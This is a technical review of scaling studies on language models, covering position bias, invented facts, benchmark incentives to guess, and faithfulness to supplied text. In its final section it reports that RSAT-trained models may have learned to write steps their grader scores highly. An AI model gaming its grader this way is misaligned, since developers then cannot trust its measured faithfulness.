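Removing the causal mask would not make a model order-invariant. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) identifies two parts of the network that make its output depend on the order of documents: the causal mask and the position encoding, which tells the network where each token is. Most decoder-only models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation at position $i$, then

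$$(q_i R_i)(k_j R_j)^{\top} = q_i R_{i-j} k_j^{\top}.$$

The score depends on the distance $i-j$, so moving an option changes its score even if every token can attend to every other token. This may explain some of the loss that remained in Flan-T5. A mask meant to enforce order invariance also needs position numbers that do not depend on the order.

The causal mask also favors the beginning of the input. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) models an untrained network in which each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. With three tokens and one layer, each token contributes a third of the last token's state. After a second layer, the first, second and third tokens contribute 61%, 28% and 11%, because the second and third tokens' states already contain part of the first. If residual connections preserve half of each old state in both layers, the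 contributions become 32%, 24% and 44%. The middle token now contributes least, which matches the "lost in the middle" pattern.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that without residual connections, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as layers increase. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that with residual connections, the outcome depends on the total strength of attention across layers, not on depth alone. So although larger models usually have more layers, this doesn't necessarily make the bias worse. The version with residual connections also matched measured influence in trained models more closely, with an average discrepancy of 0.09 compared with 0.62 for the version without them.

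Chowdhury found the same U-shaped influence in a 24-layer Qwen2 network before training, with or without rotary encoding, and it persisted after training. However, Chowdhury notes that influence is not the same as accuracy. In Li and colleagues' document test, position gaps in larger models were only 2 to 4 points, so trained models can evidently overcome much of this bias.

Training can also create position preferences. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall whole lists tended to start from the beginning, and models that had to recall only the last few items favored the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the middle worst. The larger Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, recalled nearly everything but still started from one end of the list or the other, so greater capacity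 improved recall without removing the preference. T5, which reads its input without a causal mask, showed no preference for the beginning when trained to recall whole lists.

Models also use order to find facts in a prompt. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and measured how the model's hidden state changed when the question switched from the first fact to the second. Adding the average change to the hidden state in a new list, with new names and foods, made the model answer with that list's second fact. Across all pairs of positions in four-fact lists, this produced the intended answer 84% of the time in Qwen2.5 7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding random changes instead almost never worked. The effect appeared in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

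So these models look up a fact by its place in the list as well as by the name in the question. This does not itself cause errors, since the models answered over 90% of the unaltered questions correctly. But the internal codes for later places are closer together, which makes those facts easier to confuse.

### What the inverse-permutation theorem proves

A model could become order-invariant by first sorting its input into a standard order. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) studied an easier task, in which the network must restore a shuffled list given an exact description of the shuffle. They proved that a causal network with any number of layers and any parameter values will, for every shuffle that moves at least one item, fail to restore at least one list within the positions of its input.

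Suppose the input ends with c, a, b. To store a, b, c in the last three positions, the network must put a in the first of them. But the mask hides a from that position, because a comes one position later. Storing the list in earlier positions makes the problem worse.

The proof covers a simplified network with attention layers only. Without the mask, two layers are enough for any shuffle. Two layers are also enough with the mask if blank "scratch" tokens follow the list, because those positions can use the whole list. In an experiment with lists of ten items, a small network did no better than guessing with the mask and was almost perfect without it.

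A causal model can be insensitive to order even though the theorem holds, because sorting the input is only one way to achieve invariance. For example, a single causal layer without position encodings can average all the options at the final position, and the average is the same in every order. The theorem also does not apply to a model that writes out the sorted list, since the tokens it writes come after the input.

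Alur and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may help partly by providing scratch space, whatever the reasoning contains. Leviathan and colleagues padded prompts with periods to the length of a repeated prompt and found no improvement in accuracy, which is evidence against this explanation for models that have not been trained to use such space.

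## Invented facts in models of different sizes

A model that answers without a source relies on what it retained from training. Larger models retain more, so they answer more questions correctly. A model can also avoid an error by declining to answer, but larger models are not reliably better at that.

### Why rare facts cause errors

OpenAI's argument about invented facts, which Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues set out in full in September 2025, starts with an easier task than writing. Suppose a tester mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones and asks which are true. The tester can use a language model for this by accepting every statement to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. If $|V|$ is the number of true ones, then

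$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is how often the model generates a false statement, and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the test that it gets wrong. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and how often those statements occur in the text.

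In the proof, each false statement that the test accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so if the test accepts a fraction $f$ of the false statements, the model generates them with a total probability of at least $f$. If the test rejects true statements that make up a fraction $m$ of the text, the model gives those statements a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$. Unless the model is miscalibrated, the rest of the probability $m$ must go to false statements. True and false statements each make up half the test, so $f + m$ is twice the test error.

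For some facts, no model can do well on this test. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that never saw a person's birthday in training cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. To estimate how often such facts come up, the paper uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, called the singleton rate, approximates the chance that the next example involves a fact the model has never seen. With $N$ training examples and a singleton rate of $s$, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability,

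$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If 20% of 100 million birthday examples are singletons, a well-calibrated model gets at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

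The bound holds for any training algorithm and does not depend on parameter count, so a larger model trained on the same text has the same limit. More text helps only if it repeats known facts more often than it introduces new ones.

A better model can remove other errors. OpenAI gives the example of an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". It therefore gets the choice between "her mind" and "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this limitation. The better model is not always a larger one. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of about the same size,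 spelled the word out and correctly answered 1.

The bound also depends on $\delta$ being small. Pretraining keeps it small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down. Later training can change this. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly miscalibrated. So the theorem explains why a pretrained model invents facts, but not why it continues to after developers train it to be a helpful assistant.

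### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

OpenAI attributes this to the way benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores 0.01 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests reward them for guessing.

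The researchers propose that each question state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points.

A larger model has a higher probability $p$ of answering many questions correctly, but under right-or-wrong scoring it still scores better by guessing on the rest. This is an argument about incentives rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the guessing in released models comes from benchmark scores.

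### Errors when the right answer was likely

Some wrong answers have causes other than missing knowledge. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave 3,000 short factual questions to each of nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They added up the probabilities that the model assigned, just before answering, to every first token that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 20%.

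In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 24%, "St" 12% and "C" (for "Cathedral") 13%, so variants of the right answer had about half the total probability. But the software picked the most probable single token, which was "Mos" at 31%. Adding up the variants' probabilities before choosing would have given the right answer.

Commitment failures made up a larger share of errors in larger models, rising from 16% to 41% in the Qwen models and from 16% to 47% in the Llama models. This is partly because other errors became less common. Between the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, other errors fell from 72% to 29% of all questions, while commitment failures roughly doubled, from 13% to 26%. The larger model answered 45% of the questions correctly, and the smaller one 15%.

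The title's claim that larger models "misfire despite knowing the answer" is too strong for most of these cases. In about 80% of them, the model began with a token that fit the right answer and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model knew the surname. The clearer cases, in which the first token was wrong, rose from 3% to 10% of errors in the Llama models and from 3% to 6% in the Qwen models. The scoring also marked an answer wrong unless it contained an accepted form of the right one, so some apparent failures may be correct answers worded differently.

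Training seems to affect models' confidence in these errors more than size does. In the clearer cases, the average probability of the wrong token rose with size from 31% to 57% in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 33% to 49% in the instruction-tuned Llama models. In base models of the same sizes, it stayed at about 30%. Instruction tuning therefore appears to make larger models assign more probability to a single answer, including when that answer is wrong.

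### How errors build up in long answers

A long answer contains many claims, and a mistake in one can lead to mistakes in others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, three Llama 3 models and two OLMo 3 models. The models wrote biographies for FActScore, answers to open questions for LongFact++, and descriptions of things that people had asked chatbots about for WildHallucinations. A Claude model split the answers into claims and checked each one against web search results or, for WildHallucinations, a fixed collection of web pages.

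Chakrabarti fitted the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer, $h_0$, and at the end, $h_1$, and defined degradation as the relative increase:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{h_0}.$$

On biographies, degradation rose from 2% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 230% in the largest. This increase is the basis for the paper's main claim that bigger models are less reliable.

The maximum possible degradation depends on the share of claims that are unsupported at the start of an answer. The smallest model started at 97%, so its rate could not have risen by more than about 3%. The largest started at 13.8% and could have risen by more than 600%. The table gives the rates at the start and end of an answer, and the end rates are calculated from the starting rates and the degradation.

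| Qwen3 model | Biographies, start | Biographies, end | LongFact++, start | LongFact++, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97% | 99% | 63% | 72% |
| 1.7B | 90% | 95% | 38% | 57% |
| 4B | 67% | 92% | 27% | 49% |
| 8B | 42% | 69% | 21% | 42% |
| 14B | 16% | 36% | 19% | 34% |
| 32B | 14% | 45% | 11% | 28% |

The 32-billion-parameter model makes far fewer errors than the 0.6-billion one throughout the answer, though it loses more of its initial accuracy. On LongFact++, the error rate at the end of the answer falls with every increase in size. On biographies, the 32-billion model has a slightly higher final error rate than the 14-billion one, but the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

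WildHallucinations is less favorable to large models. At the start of an answer, 45% of the 32-billion-parameter model's claims are unsupported. By the end, the figure is about 85%, compared with 92% for the smallest model and 82% for the 4-billion-parameter one. The largest model's advantage is large at the start of an answer and small or absent at the end. This test covered only 48 topics, so the estimates are rough.

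Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of unsupported to supported claims, have no ceiling, so they allow a fairer comparison of growth. On LongFact++, log-odds rise over the course of an answer by 0.40 in the smallest Qwen3 model, 1.00 at 4 billion parameters, 0.81 at 14 billion and 1.14 at 32 billion. On biographies, the increase is largest at 4 billion. Errors therefore grow faster in the 4-billion-parameter model than in the smallest, but growth shows no steady trend in larger models. Among the Llama models, log-odds grow fastest in the smallest model on biographies but slowest in that model on LongFact++.

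The growth need not come from earlier mistakes, because a biography usually opens with a person's nationality and profession and turns later to dates and minor works, which are harder to remember. To look for an effect of earlier mistakes, Chakrabarti compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one, within answers that contained both kinds. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, 50% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one, a ratio of 1.71. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80% and 74%, a ratio of 1.08. The ratio rises with model size, but the difference is 20 or 21 percentage points in all three models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

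These later errors are also harder to detect by asking the model again. Semantic entropy, which measures how much its repeated answers disagree in meaning, was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run.

### Changing how the model picks its words

If earlier mistakes cause later ones, changing a few tokens should improve the rest of the answer. Chakrabarti tested this in six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using a larger model of the same family as a guide. For each possible next token $x$, the gap between the two models is

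$$g(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{guide}}(x).$$

When the model gave unusually little probability to the guide's preferred token, the software replaced its probabilities for the next few tokens with

$$q(x) \propto p_{\text{model}}(x)\, e^{-\lambda\,(g(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\, g(x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap. The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the formula suppresses tokens whose gap is far from the average, and $\nu$ keeps the average itself unchanged. The aim is to reduce the spread of the disagreement without moving the model closer to the guide on average.

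The software's interventions removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. The share of unsupported claims fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, and it fell from 45.7% to 11.9% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The software intervened on only 16 to 48 tokens in answers of about 250 tokens, and the answers kept their length and nearly the same number of claims.

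The percentages are probably too high, because Chakrabarti picked the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen3 and OLMo results come from 20 to 23 answers each. The evidence that the effect is real is stronger than the evidence for its size, because settings that should have widened the disagreement produced little or no improvement in these models. Disturbing the text is therefore not enough to reduce errors.

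In a second experiment, Chakrabarti applied the same method between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. This result is weaker evidence because Chakrabarti had selected pairs whose second claim was wrong, so any change could only help.

In both experiments, the small model still needs a large one to guide it. The guide must run alongside the small model at every token and determines which tokens count as outliers, so its knowledge can affect the answer even though the average gap stays fixed. An operator who can run the guide could also have it write the answer. Chakrabarti describes the results as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, not as a method ready for use.

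### Software that does not exist

Questions about things that do not exist can lead models to invent facts. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters on 270 programming requests that no one could fulfill. Some were theoretically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package, file or feature that sounded real but did not exist. The table shows how often models supplied invented code or claims, including cases where they expressed doubts first.

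| Model size | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A likely explanation is that textbooks and papers explain why some algorithms are impossible, whereas almost no text lists packages that don't exist. A model may be unable to distinguish an invented name from a real one that rarely appeared in its training data. Models invented content for only 14% of requests with a misspelled real package name, but for 94% of those with a well-formed fictional JavaScript package.

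One request was for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. Such errors are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. Checking names against a package registry would catch many of these errors at any model size.

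The size groups also differ in age and training. All the models up to 7 billion parameters date from 2023 or 2024, and all the largest ones from 2025 or 2026. Comparisons within families give mixed results. Qwen2.5-Coder invented content on 69% of the requests at 7 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion. The two gpt-oss models, which have 21 billion and 117 billion parameters and share a training recipe, both did so on 46%. The larger one invented content slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but was no better on plausible names.

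Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, had a 29% rate of invented facts, well below the 53% of the larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 68%, almost twice that of the Qwen2.5-Coder model of the same size, so reasoning did not guarantee a low rate either.

MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, had the best result. It invented content on 23% of all the requests, but on half of those for JavaScript and Rust packages. On 28 of 361 prompts, it used up its limit of 16,384 tokens without answering, and eight of those 28 had solutions. Dasu and colleagues counted unfinished answers to impossible requests as failures, which added about five percentage points to the model's rate. Excessive caution was otherwise rare, with one wrongful refusal in 1,547 responses to solvable requests.

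### Accuracy, guessing and overall error in current models

The broadest comparison of current models comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without tools, under an instruction to answer only if confident. For $n$ questions, $c$ correct answers and $i$ wrong ones, the test reports

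$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{n-c}, \qquad \text{index} = 100\,\frac{c-i}{n}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer. The remainder are mostly abstentions, with some partly correct answers. The overall error rate, $i/n$, covers all questions and equals accuracy minus the index, in percentage points. The table combines the 2025 results with later figures from Artificial Analysis's leaderboards. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate comes from arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post that relays the company's data. The error rates and the hallucination rates of Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1 are calculated from the published figures.

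| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 69% | 22% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions. Haiku answered few questions correctly and declined to answer most of the others, while Fable answered many more correctly but usually answered the rest incorrectly instead of declining. The comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the questions in October and removed those that had become too easy.

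Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the newest of these leaderboards from Artificial Analysis, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54 against Fable's 46. The third-highest accuracy is 66%, and no Gemini model is in the top three, so Carbon answered at most about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It gave fewer correct answers than Fable but also made fewer errors.

Size seems to help mainly with accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 may have led on accuracy that year because of its large number of parameters and heavy pretraining. Hallucination rates show no such link to size. According to arrowtsx.dev, the rate was 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. The lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A rate that low means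 the model almost never gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, which is possible even for a model that can answer few questions correctly.

A low hallucination rate alone therefore doesn't make a model useful. In the 2025 test, a model that declined every question would have scored zero on the index and ranked fourth out of 36.

Developers' own hallucination figures may use different questions and a different denominator. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to make the numbers its best estimate of the available model's performance. A rate of 2% could mean 2% of all claims, all answers, or only the questions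 the model could not answer, and these would describe very different models.

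## Faithfulness to supplied text in models of different sizes

When the input contains a document, a model has to use it rather than remember the facts. Larger models are usually better at finding the right passage, but they are not reliably better at following a passage that contradicts what they learned in training, or at saying that a document contains no answer. Training objectives can affect faithfulness more than size does.

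Suppose a user gives a model a stack of leases and asks about one of them. The model may miss the relevant clause and report the rent from another lease. It may find the clause but override it with something it remembers, such as the usual notice period. It may report the clause correctly and add a detail that the lease does not contain. If the lease has no clause about pets, the model may state a pet deposit anyway. Size affects these failures differently, so a single faithfulness score can hide opposite trends. (Small models can also make poor use of a passage just because it comes last, as the section on the inside of the network explained.)

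### Accurate readers that invent answers

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) uses a test called RIKER to measure separately how accurately models read documents and how often they make up answers. Roig filled a database with fictional people, companies and leases and generated documents from it, so every question has a known answer. About half the questions need one document and about 40% need several. The rest ask about something that isn't in the documents, such as a nonexistent tenant or the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause, and the only right response is "unknown" or "not applicable". The table shows results for some of the models when given 128,000 tokens of documents.

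| Model | Correct, one document | Correct, several documents | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 2% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33% | 7% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 16% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65% | 18% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75% | 32% | 33% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83% | 62% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Qwen3 235B | 92% | 76% | 20% |

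Each larger Llama model is better at finding answers in the supplied documents. On questions the documents don't answer, the rate of invented answers rises to 71% at 8 billion parameters and then falls. The 405-billion-parameter model invents answers about as often as the 1-billion-parameter model, which finds almost nothing in the documents. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 is good at finding answers but still invents them for almost half of the questions the documents don't answer.

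Differences between model families can matter more than size. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reads single documents slightly better than the largest Llama, which has about 100 times as many parameters, and the two models invent answers about equally often.

The invention rates are less precise than the reading scores because only about 30 questions in this set had no answer, though each model answered every question eight times. In a set with shorter inputs and about 11 such questions, Qwen3-Next invented answers 41% of the time, compared with 10% here. Longer inputs are unlikely to cut the invention rate to a quarter, so the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Overall performance can also collapse on very long inputs. When inputs grew from 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, GLM-4.6's accuracy on single documents fell from 91% to 47%, and its invention rate rose from 23%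 to 79%.

### Text that contradicts what a model remembers

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested how GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters handle a passage that conflicts with their training. They asked each model questions in several wordings, kept the questions it answered consistently, and wrote passages that agreed or disagreed with its answers. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradictory passage might attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one to a witch's dance party.

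When told to answer only from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted the model's memory. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its memory. It was also influenced by the passage when told to ignore it and answer from memory. In that case, it was right 89% of the time with an agreeing passage, 72% with an implausible contradiction and 34% with a plausible one. Its answers seem to depend partly on which account is more plausible, regardless of the instructions.

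Conflict between the passage and a model's memory had little effect when the task was just to copy a sentence from the passage. Asking for an explanation or repeating the passage made models rely more on the text. This helped on tasks that required the text but hurt on tasks that required memory. GPT-5.2 can be compared only loosely with the smaller models because each model answered its own set of questions.

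*When Less is More*, the compression study mentioned at the start, covers a much wider range of sizes. It used Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models to compress text into a numerical code, and the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model rebuilt the text from every compressor's code. The researchers altered facts in some passages, for example stating that Einstein was born in France, and later asked about them. Other questions tested relations, such as who called whom. The table shows the results when the code had one slot for every 16 tokens of text. Word overlap is BLEU, a standard measure of how closely the rebuilt text matches the original wording.

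| Compressor | Altered facts, correct | Relations, correct | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 83% | 83% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67% | 66% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78% | 83% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 83% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 70% | 67% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65% | 60% | 0.86 |

Accuracy peaks at 3 or 4 billion parameters and is 16 to 23 points lower in the largest models, while word overlap stays about the same or rises. The mismatch is larger with one slot for every four tokens. At that setting, the 32-billion-parameter compressor has an overlap of 0.97 on web text but answers only 60% of the relation questions about that text correctly, while the 4-billion-parameter compressor has an overlap of 0.94 and answers 87% correctly. The few words the larger compressor changed would have to include a large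 share of the words that show who did what.

The study attributes the larger models' worse results to their codes, which leave more continuations plausible to the decoder, so it picks a likely one over the true one. It found that the decoder was less certain of each original token when it worked from a larger model's code, and that accuracy on relations was lower where this uncertainty was higher. Decoder size does not seem to be the cause, since the 32-billion-parameter compressor still did worse than the 4-billion one when its decoder was equally large.

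The damage also affects ordinary questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several passages, scores were 33 with the original text, 24 with text rebuilt from the smallest Qwen3 compressor's codes, 15 with text rebuilt from the largest one's, and 9 with no text. However, a different training recipe may suit the large compressors better. All the compressors used the same recipe, and the study varied the balance between its two training objectives only for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models.

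### When the supplied text is wrong

*PHRBENCH* (2026) also reports that bad context harms stronger models more, but it tests almost the opposite of faithfulness. It gave 18 models 460 questions about chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, each with an added statement that was either true or false. One question is which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point, and the false statement is that more branched alcohols boil at higher temperatures. A good model should reject that statement, whereas in the compression study it should preserve the claim that Einstein was born in France.

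False statements lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and by more in larger models. Larger models were also more accurate when given a true statement, so the last column shows the loss as a share of that accuracy.

| Model | True statement | False statement | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.5% | 38.0% | 6.5 | 15% |
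| Qwen2.5 32B | 46.8% | 39.6% | 7.2 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 31.9% | 2.3 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.4% | 40.9% | 7.5 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.5% | 41.0% | 7.5 | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.5% | 48.3% | 7.2 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 27% |

In Qwen2.5, the loss of correct answers doubles with model size, but the share of correct answers lost stays constant, so the larger models lose more because they had more to lose. That does not explain the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 results, where the share lost also grows.

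Larger models still usually end up with higher scores, but the table shows two exceptions. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scores below the 8-billion one, and GPT-5.2, the most accurate of all 18 models when the statements are true, scores below GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.2's responses averaged only about 45 tokens, so it wrote out almost no reasoning and might do better if it wrote more.

Larger models also corrected false statements more often, with the rate rising from 8% to 26% of responses across the Qwen2.5 models and from 26% to 39% across the Qwen3 models. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model accepted the false statement less often than the 8-billion-parameter one (33% of responses versus 47%), but its accuracy fell by about five times as many points. This may be partly because accepting a false statement lowers accuracy only when the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

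Real documents often contradict each other, so a model has to decide which to follow. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 such cases. The hardest ones with a definite answer were inferential conflicts, in which some of the evidence leads to a wrong conclusion, for example through a faulty step in a diagnosis. Scale helped with these, as accuracy rose from 36% for the smaller gpt-oss model to 44% for the larger one. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 25%, and the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also scored only 44%.

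On cases with planted misinformation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more faithful to the supplied evidence than GPT-5 but less accurate. The evidence supported 90% of the claims in Gemini's answers and 83% of those in GPT-5's, while Gemini reached the right conclusion in 39% of cases and GPT-5 in 62%.

In other cases, the summary needed to cover every source. Yang and colleagues scored how unevenly each summary used its sources, where 0 means equal use. When the sources described different things with the same name, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 39.8 and the larger one 31.9. The larger model was therefore more balanced, although the researchers cite this pair as evidence that balance does not improve steadily with capability. Order had a strong effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The first of the three sources accounted for 69% of the measured contribution to these summaries, about twice an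 equal share.

### Lessons that agents barely use

Some supplied text has little influence on models of any size. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. These agents store past experience, either as full records of successful attempts or as condensed lessons, and receive it with later tasks. The researchers altered the stored text and checked whether the agents' success rates changed.

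One system was tested with six Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models completed more tasks, and damage to the full records mattered far more than damage to the lessons. Even at 32 billion parameters, replacing the lessons with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols made little difference. Each model had written its own lessons, so the larger ones should have had better advice to follow.

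A second system gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only lessons, without full records. Removing the lessons lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks. But when Zhao and colleagues kept the lessons section and filled it with meaningless symbols, success barely fell and sometimes rose slightly. The section's presence apparently helped more than its content did, so the full records were not the only reason the lessons' content had little effect.

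Ignoring a lesson is not necessarily a mistake, because many of the lessons were too vague to guide any particular action, and on some tasks the model did not need them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that insensitivity to lessons does not change with model size than that agents disregard useful instructions.

### Rewards for right answers and for supported claims

The strongest evidence that scale improves faithfulness comes from small models trained to be faithful. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about tables and cite the cells behind each step of reasoning. The models first imitated 900 worked examples. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score on its own outputs, then rewarded correct answers, valid citations and steps that the cited cells supported. To measure support,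 a separate small model estimated the probability that the cited cells implied each step, and the table shows the average.

| Model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.97 |

Faithfulness rises with model size both before and after reinforcement learning. Before it, the largest model scores only about 0.1 higher than the smallest, whereas reinforcement learning adds 0.6 on average. Among the Qwen models trained this way, scores level off with size partly because the maximum is 1. Their distance from a perfect score still shrinks by more than half with each increase in size, from 0.15 to 0.05 to 0.02.

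The trained models' scores are probably too high, because the same small model supplied the reward and graded the final test, so the models may have learned to write steps that it scores highly. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy did not check the results with human readers. When they removed the reward for supported steps, faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.03, well below the two largest models' scores before reinforcement learning, so rewarding only the other goals apparently made faithfulness worse.

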